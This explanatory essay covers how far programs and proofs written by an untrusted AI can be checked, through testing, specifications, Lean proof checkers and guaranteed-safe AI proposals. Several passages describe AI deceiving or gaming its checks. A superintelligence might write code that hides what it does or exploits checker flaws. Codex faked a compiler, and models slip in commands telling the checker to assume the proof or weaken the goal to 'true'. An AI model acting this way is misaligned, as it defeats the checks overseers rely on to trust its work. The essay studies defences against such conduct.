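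Drexler considered a similar situation in a chapter on using risky AI to develop safe AI. Developers have a powerful system that they neither understand nor trust. They go back to an earlier version, repeat its development in different ways, and have the resulting systems compete to produce the most compact "learning kernel", a program that can use data and computing power to produce other systems for tasks such as translation, chemistry or spacecraft design. Because compactness counts heavily, the winning kernel should contain almost nothing that it doesn't need for learning. Drexler argued that it would therefore have almost no knowledge of the world, and so no basis for a harmful plan.

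Barstad and Drexler both use competition to make programs shorter, which leaves less room for anything harmful. But Barstad wants people to be able to understand the finished program, while Drexler's argument is meant to work even if nobody can. The weak point in Drexler's plan is that a useful kernel has to go on to produce systems that learn about the world, and removing dangerous knowledge from the kernel doesn't guarantee that those systems will be safe.

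### Objections and replies

Barstad wrote his posts as conversations with an imaginary friend, who objects at one point that many useful tasks may require general intelligence. A program that could do them would no longer be narrow, and might be as hard to check as the AI that wrote it. Barstad said he had no watertight answer, though his "gut feeling" was somewhat optimistic.

He was optimistic mainly because many kinds of intelligence involve searching through possibilities. A chess program searches for moves, a theorem prover for steps in a proof and a programmer for lines of code. If narrow programs for these tasks used much the same search procedure, people could test the procedure on tasks where good results are easy to recognise, then use it on tasks where they aren't.

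The imaginary friend replied that a program also needs a way to score what it finds, and that even a perfect search is useless if the score doesn't reflect what people want. Barstad answered that other narrow programs could help improve the score, and that an imperfect one is often good enough. For example, a rough measure of how readable code is would still lead to more readable code, and people would notice obvious omissions. This is less reassuring for a measure of whether a drug's benefits justify its risks, because a powerful search might exploit whatever the measure left out, as in the example of the hospital's recorded infections.

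The friend also pointed out that earlier AI researchers had tried to build intelligence out of readable rules. Their expert systems applied large collections of hand-written rules, but largely failed to cope with the complexity of the real world. Barstad replied that a superintelligence could write far more and far better rules. He added that many people had also thought protein folding was beyond computers.

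Protein folding supports only part of Barstad's case. AlphaFold, the DeepMind program that made the breakthrough in predicting protein structures, is specialised, and scientists can test its predictions against measured structures. Its success shows that narrow programs can solve problems that once looked hopeless. But AlphaFold is a large neural network, so it is not transparent in Barstad's sense, and it doesn't show that readable programs can solve such problems.

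Another difficulty is that some programs have to reason while they run. Nobody can write out all the right moves before a chess game, because they depend on what the opponent does. Research can be similar, since the result of one experiment affects which should come next. A program that ran a whole search for a cancer treatment would have to interpret surprising results and change its plans, and people would have to trust it almost as much as the original AI. Barstad would confine each program's reasoning to one task and divide the work among many programs. That seems feasible for calculating how a molecule binds to a protein, but much harder for deciding what to study next.

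John Maxwell, a reader of *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*, argued that a superintelligence is hard to confine and could write code that does something other than what it appears to do, or exploit a flaw in the software that checks its output. He thought precautions like Barstad's could reduce the risk but not remove it, and might be worth combining with others. He also thought formal proofs might not help much, because people would first have to state exactly what the program should do, and they couldn't trust an unfriendly AI to do that for them.

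### A sketch without a test

Barstad described his involvement in the subject as a "hobby interest" and said he had an outline, not a detailed and watertight plan. The page *AGI-assisted Alignment*, which collects his series, describes it as ongoing but lists only three posts. He intended argument networks for future AI with superhuman abilities, not for the systems of the time. Nobody appears to have published a test of the proposal as a whole.

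Researchers have built systems that resemble parts of this proposal. One reader pointed Barstad to DreamCoder, which learns to solve problems by writing small programs and reusing pieces of them, and to deep symbolic regression, which uses a neural network to find short formulas that fit a set of data. People can read such a formula and test it on new measurements without understanding the network that found it. However, these systems were designed to find programs and formulas that worked, and had no incentive to hide anything.

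Testing Barstad's premise would require an AI that was trying to mislead people. Researchers could secretly instruct a model to promote a wrong answer, ask it for advice in some trials and for a program in others, and compare how often reviewers noticed the deception. A fair comparison would have to give reviewers the same amount of time in both cases and include questions that the program's tests did not cover.

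## How far a program written by an AI can be checked

People ask an AI for a narrow program because they hope it will be easier to check than advice. They can run the program on examples, read its code, or ask for a mathematical proof that it does what they asked. Testing covers only the inputs they try, and reading depends on what the reader notices. A proof can cover every input, but it shows only that the program meets the written specification.

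### What testing can rule out

Suppose an AI writes a program that calculates drug doses. Testers run it on 10,000 patient records chosen at random, and every dose is right. If the program fails on a fraction *p* of records, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The chance that a program with error rate *p* passes all *n* trials falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If 10,000 trials find no errors, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 0.03 per cent. A hospital system that calculates a million doses a year could still get up to 300 of them wrong.

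Testing is a poor way to find very rare faults, because lowering the limit on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many trials. A million random trials would miss a fault that affects one input in a billion with probability (1 − 10⁻⁹)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 99.9 per cent. Testers would need about three billion trials for a 95 per cent chance of hitting it at least once. Testing every input is rarely possible. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

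The 0.03 per cent figure also assumes that the test records resemble the patients the program will be used for. Testing on ten thousand adult records provides almost no evidence that the doses for newborn babies are right. Good testers also deliberately try awkward cases, such as a missing weight or the largest permitted age. This finds more faults, but the formula doesn't apply to those cases because the testers didn't choose them at random. Anyone who hides a fault on purpose can make it appear only with an input that testers are very unlikely to try.

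### What readers catch

A rule that affects one patient in a billion may take up a whole line of code, which a reader can see however rarely it runs. Reading the code can therefore find faults that random testing would almost certainly miss. It can also expose cheating, such as Codex's fake C compiler.

But people who check programs miss many faults. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, students accepted almost half of the trained model's faulty programs, even though they could run the code. More time and more readers don't always solve the problem. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) mentions a security flaw in Bash, a program for typing commands to a computer, that went undiscovered for 25 years.

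Longer programs also take longer to read. At 500 lines an hour, a reader would need 500 hours to get through a program of 250,000 lines, and would have to remember the early parts well enough to notice a conflict with the later ones.

### Specifying and proving a sorting program

A proof can replace most of this reading, but people first need a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do. Sorting a list of numbers is a good example because the program is short and the specification is easy to get wrong.

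In the program below, `[]` is the empty list and `x :: xs` is a list whose first item is `x` and whose remaining items are `xs`.

```
sort []        = []
sort (x :: xs) = insert x (sort xs)

insert x []        = [x]
insert x (y :: ys) = if x ≤ y then x :: y :: ys
                     else y :: insert x ys
```

To sort a list, the program sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and then inserts the first item in the right place. The specification has two conditions, which must hold for every list:

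- No item in the output is larger than the item after it.
- Every value occurs as many times in the output as in the input.

The proof starts with `insert`. When `insert` adds `x` to a list, it either puts `x` at the front or keeps the first item and inserts `x` further along. It never drops or copies anything, so the new list contains the old items plus one `x`.

If the old list was sorted, so is the new one. When `x` is no larger than the first item `y`, it belongs at the front. When `x` is larger, `y` stays first and `x` is inserted into the shorter list `ys`. We can assume that inserting into a shorter sorted list works, because the argument starts from the empty list and builds up one item at a time. Inserting `x` into `ys` therefore gives a sorted list, and since none of its items is smaller than `y`, the list stays sorted when `y` is put in front.

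The same reasoning applies to `sort`. It is correct for the empty list. If it is correct for lists of some length, it is correct for lists with one more item, because `insert` adds that item without losing anything or breaking the order. The program is therefore correct for lists of every length, including lists that nobody tests.

Now suppose the author of the specification forgets the second condition. This program passes:

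```
sort xs = []
```

If a specification for a sorting program requires only that no item be larger than the next, a program that always returns an empty list provably meets it. Requiring the output to have the same length as the input doesn't help much, since a program could return a list of zeros. Requiring instead that the same values appear is too weak if the specification doesn't say how many times each must appear. A program could then turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3], and a hospital using it to sort patients by urgency would lose one of two patients with the same score from its list.

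The full specification also doesn't limit how long the program can take. Given a million items in reverse order, the program makes about 500 billion comparisons, while better methods need about 20 million. A user who needs a fast program has to add a time limit to the specification and ask for a proof that the program meets it.

### Proof checkers

People make mistakes in proofs, so they have computers check them. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively at the level of basic logic and the foundations of mathematics. Leonardo de Moura introduced Lean in 2013 while at Microsoft, and it is the most popular proof checker among mathematicians. Its small core program, called the kernel, checks every step, no matter who wrote the proof, and accepts a step only if it follows from the rules.

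Dafny and Verus, two systems for checking software, leave more of the reasoning to automatic solvers. The programmer states what must be true before and after each piece of code runs, and adds hints such as a fact that stays true every time a loop repeats. A solver then tries to complete the proof. If the solver fails, the program may be wrong or the hints may not be enough.

Few programmers formally verified their programs before AI because, according to *DafnyBench* (2024), verifying a program could take more than ten times as much human work as writing it. Formal proofs in mathematics took even more work. Hales's formal proof about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 work-years.

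### Why Rice's theorem is not an obstacle

Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, limits how programs can be checked but does not make checking impossible. It applies to any property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack, such as sorting lists correctly. No procedure can take an arbitrary program and always determine whether it has that property.

To see why, suppose somebody had a perfect detector for sorting programs. Take any program *P* and any input *w*, and build a new program *Q* that does the following:

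1. Run *P* on *w* and ignore the result.
2. Sort the list that the user supplied.

*Q* sorts the list if *P* eventually stops and never reaches that step if *P* runs forever, so *Q* is a sorting program exactly when *P* stops. The detector would therefore reveal whether any given program stops on any given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

The theorem rules out a universal detector for programs that come without explanation. People who order a program don't need such a detector, because they can require its author to supply a proof and reject the program if the proof is missing or fails. Checking a finite proof is a mechanical task that always ends.

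However, they will reject some correct programs. Suppose *P* searches for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stops if it finds one. If a counterexample exists, *Q* is a correct sorting program, but nobody can prove it until somebody settles the conjecture. Rejecting *Q* matters little, because the sorting program above does the same job and has a short proof. An AI asked for a program can choose one that it knows how to prove correct.

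Even with that freedom, some useful programs may have no proof short enough to find. Experiments are needed to measure how often AI can find one.

### How often AI can write verified programs

Bursuc and colleagues named the task "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", where a person describes a program loosely and accepts what the AI produces. They assembled 12,504 formal specifications and tested nine models on most of them. Each model received a specification, wrote a program with a proof, and saw any error messages from the checker. For most tasks, it had five attempts.

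| Language | Tasks the best single model solved | Tasks at least one model solved |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% | 26.8% |

The models usually had little trouble writing the program but failed on the proof. They had improved quickly at a related task, supplying the missing hints for programs that people had written in Dafny. The best result rose from 68 per cent in June 2024 to 89 per cent in 2025.

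Most of the 2025 tasks had solutions of less than 100 lines, and a solution could pass the checker without solving the intended problem. Bursuc and colleagues read a random sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications poorly translated from another language. In roughly a quarter of the successes, then, the proof was valid but the specification did not match what its author meant.

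They also had to guard against cheating. A model can insert a command that tells the checker to assume whatever the proof needs, or change the required result to "true", which every program satisfies. The researchers blocked such edits and searched the solutions for them. Later projects use similar precautions. In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026), software extracts the specification from the finished program and compares it with the original to catch any clause the model has added, dropped or altered. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) describes checks for missing guarantees, guarantees that are trivially true and commands that bypass the proof.

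These checks protect a specification from the AI, but they don't help if the specification was wrong from the start. The best evidence of how often this happens comes from CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean. Given only an English description, the AI must write a formal specification and prove it equivalent to a reference specification that people wrote and the AI hasn't seen. It must then write the program and prove that the program meets the reference. In the original tests in 2025, the best systems completed one of the 161 problems.

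In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026), three newer AI agents completed up to 59 of the problems in CLEVER. The agents reported that many of the remaining problems were impossible because the reference specification was wrong. Sosso and colleagues sent these findings to CLEVER's creators, who accepted all of them. In total, 80 of the 161 reference specifications had errors. An earlier project that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18.

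On problems with sound specifications, the three agents succeeded between 75 and 96 per cent of the time. Nearly every system once failed at this task. Some of the improvement since 2025 probably comes from better tools and more time, since the original tests allowed only ten minutes per problem.

In thirteen other problems, the English description allowed more than one reasonable reading, and the agent had picked a different one from the reference. Sosso and colleagues then asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write out all the reasonable readings of 105 problems. It produced 290 specifications, of which only 15 matched a reference. Most mismatches came from faulty references, but even where the reference was sound, listing alternatives added only four matches. A person who asks for a program in English may have to choose between formal readings they had never thought to distinguish.

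The faults in CLEVER were in specifications for single functions, written by researchers who knew Lean and had good reason to get them right. Specifications for realistic software are longer. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* reports a median specification length of 16 lines for the programs in *DafnyBench* and 117 for SWE-Proof, a set of 500 tasks drawn from real software projects. Harder problems also take more attempts. When *AxDafny* (2026) tested agents on competition programming problems, the agents kept improving over 15 rounds of feedback from the checker, with gains of between 25 and 33 per cent. The project also translated verified programs into Python and ran the competition's ordinary tests on them, which is an easy way to catch a specification that has left something out.

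### The mathematics of late 2026

Mathematicians already state their questions precisely, so they avoid much of the trouble with specifications. This makes mathematics in late 2026 the clearest case of people believing an AI's answers because a machine had checked them.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. About 45 per cent of the manuscripts came with Lean code, but none of the withdrawn ones did, as Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out. Lean would have rejected a step that depended on a wrong sign.

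The withdrawals alone are weak evidence that checking works. They came from a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so the error could easily have occurred by chance among those without it. The way the checker works is a stronger reason to trust the checked results.

A reader still has to find out what Lean has checked. Of 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main result. One paper gives a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more, but someone who saw the Lean file without reading it could easily have believed that a machine had checked the whole paper.

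Even a short statement can be wrong. Xena gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which should say that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this version is false. The mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and trying to would soon reveal the problem. The dangerous mistakes make a statement too easy to prove, as when the sorting specification doesn't mention the items.

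Some statements are long because they depend on many definitions. The company Axiom used AI to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem about the basic building blocks of symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Xena had not met anyone who had carefully checked them all. Xena considered the proof the best evidence that the definitions were right, since a wrong definition would probably have made the theorem false. That reasoning works well here because mathematicians already accept the theorem, but it would work badly for a new claim about a drug, where nobody knows in advance whether the correct statement is true.

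### An answer that experts did not expect

In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof, with a version in Lean, that the exponent of matrix multiplication is 9/4. A matrix is a square table of numbers, and the exponent describes how fast the work of multiplying two matrices grows with their size. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps for matrices with *n* rows. By 2024, mathematicians had reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.371, and many expected the true value to be 2. Doubling *n* would then multiply the work by about 4, but with an exponent of 9/4, even the best method multiplies it by about 4.8.

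People had less reason than usual to accept this answer on trust, because it contradicted what many specialists expected and its 111-page argument relies on other new manuscripts. But Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes the Lean statement as short and readable. It defines a program as a sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, counts each operation as one unit, requires the output to equal the product of the two matrices exactly, and gives 9/4 as the best possible exponent. A tool called Comparator can confirm that a proof establishes exactly this statement and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so a mathematician can read one short file and let the computer check the rest.

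The Lean statement is slightly narrower than the theorem in the manuscript, which also allows programs to divide. Maier notes that this makes little difference, because Volker Strassen showed in 1973 that, over infinite number systems, removing division doesn't change the exponent.

Several mathematicians have also independently proved part of the result, that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable. Shpilka (2026) wrote up the method for other researchers in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*. A Lean proof can give researchers confidence in the answer, but they still want to know why it is true.

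### Bugs in the checker

A proof checker is itself a program, so it can have faults. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an incorrect AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add 1 when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Two independently written proof checkers, Lean and nanoda, accepted the disproof.

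De Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a certain kind of definition. The copy of nanoda was a week old and still had a different fault, which its developers had already fixed. The false proof was built so that the old nanoda would accept the expression Lean ignored. De Moura's team fixed Lean an hour after receiving a short report of the problem.

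De Moura argued that checking a proof twice still works, because fooling both programs took two unrelated faults and an outdated copy of nanoda. The computer scientist Lawrence Paulson responded to this kind of argument in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), writing that he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main one had accepted. He added that researchers had found similar faults in Isabelle and many other proof assistants. His observation is a good reason not to assume that two checkers are twice as safe as one, but an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have caught this proof.

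Lean's developers responded by proving a checker correct. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes how Breitner created con-leche, a checker with a proof that it never accepts a false statement. Claude wrote the program and the proof under his supervision. In November 2026, when Levent Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, mathematicians used con-leche to check it.

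According to *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026), the proof about con-leche depends on the consistency of standard set theory and on the ordinary Lean kernel, which checked it. A fault in the software that turns con-leche into a running program could also cause errors. Breitner therefore had AI translate con-leche into another programming language, and proved that the two versions follow the same method. Lean users can now run a proof through several checkers with one command.

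Breitner had not seen an AI exploit a bug in Lean unless someone had asked it to. The remaining risk of accepting a false proof seems small compared with the risk of a bad specification, because a false proof has to get past several checkers that experts are actively trying to break, while only one person may read the specification.

### Proofs about the physical world

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, proposed extending this approach from software to AI systems that act in the world. Max Tegmark, a physicist who also worked on the vericoding benchmark, was among them. Their proposal has three parts:

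- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right.

A safety proof may limit the probability of harm rather than establish complete safety. With such a proof, nobody has to understand the AI or trust its motives, just as nobody has to trust the author of a sorting program that comes with a proof. A proof could also cover situations that haven't arisen yet, whereas testing can only sample an AI's behaviour.

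Suppose an AI controls a pump that drips a drug into a patient's blood. A simple world model says that the concentration *c* changes at the rate

d*c*/d*t* = *u*/*V* − *kc*,

where *u* is the amount pumped per hour, *V* is the volume through which the drug spreads and *k* is the fraction the body removes per hour. If the pump never exceeds a rate *U*, and the concentration starts below *U*/(*kV*), it can never rise above that value, because at that point the body removes the drug at least as fast as the pump adds it. With *V* = 40 litres, *k* = 0.1 and a maximum of 20 milligrams an hour, the limit is 20/(0.1 × 40) = 5 milligrams per litre. This holds whatever the AI decides, as long as it respects the maximum rate.

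If the pump is used on a patient with failing kidneys, whose body removes the drug at a quarter of the normal rate, the concentration can rise to 20 milligrams per litre, four times the supposed limit. Every step of the proof is still correct, but the world model assumed that the patient removes the drug at the normal rate.

Engineers could allow for this by assuming only that *k* is at least 0.025. To keep the same limit, they would have to restrict the pump to 5 milligrams an hour. A patient with healthy kidneys would then never get above 1.25 milligrams per litre, which might be too little to help. A more cautious model makes the guarantee more reliable, but it can make the system less useful. Measuring each patient's kidney function would help with this problem, but only if somebody had realised that kidney function matters.

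Critics of proof-based safety argue that getting the world model and the specification right is harder than proving the theorem. John Maxwell raised the problem of specifications in his comment on *Getting from an unaligned AGI to an aligned AGI?*. The faults in CLEVER support him, since researchers got half of the specifications wrong even for small functions that did not involve the physical world.

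The difficulty is greater when the effects depend on how people respond. A hospital might want proof that an AI adviser never misleads patients. An adviser can mislead a patient by leaving out a risk, so proving that every sentence is true would not be enough. Proving that patients end up with accurate beliefs would require a model of how each of them will understand the advice, and there is no equation for that comparable to the one for the pump. People may also change how they behave once they hear that the adviser is "proven safe".

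Supporters can answer that AI will help with specifications and models as well as proofs. AI agents found the faults in CLEVER that people had missed, which is some evidence for this. But the agents could compare the formal versions with clear English descriptions and worked examples, and CLEVER's creators could confirm each finding by looking at it. An AI's suggested model of how a drug affects the body over twenty years would be much harder to confirm.

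Engineers can still prove narrower claims about the pump's software, such as that it never requests more than the maximum rate. Doctors would have to support the claim about kidneys with measurements. If they examined 10,000 randomly chosen patients and none removed the drug more slowly than the model allows, they could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.03 per cent of similar patients do.
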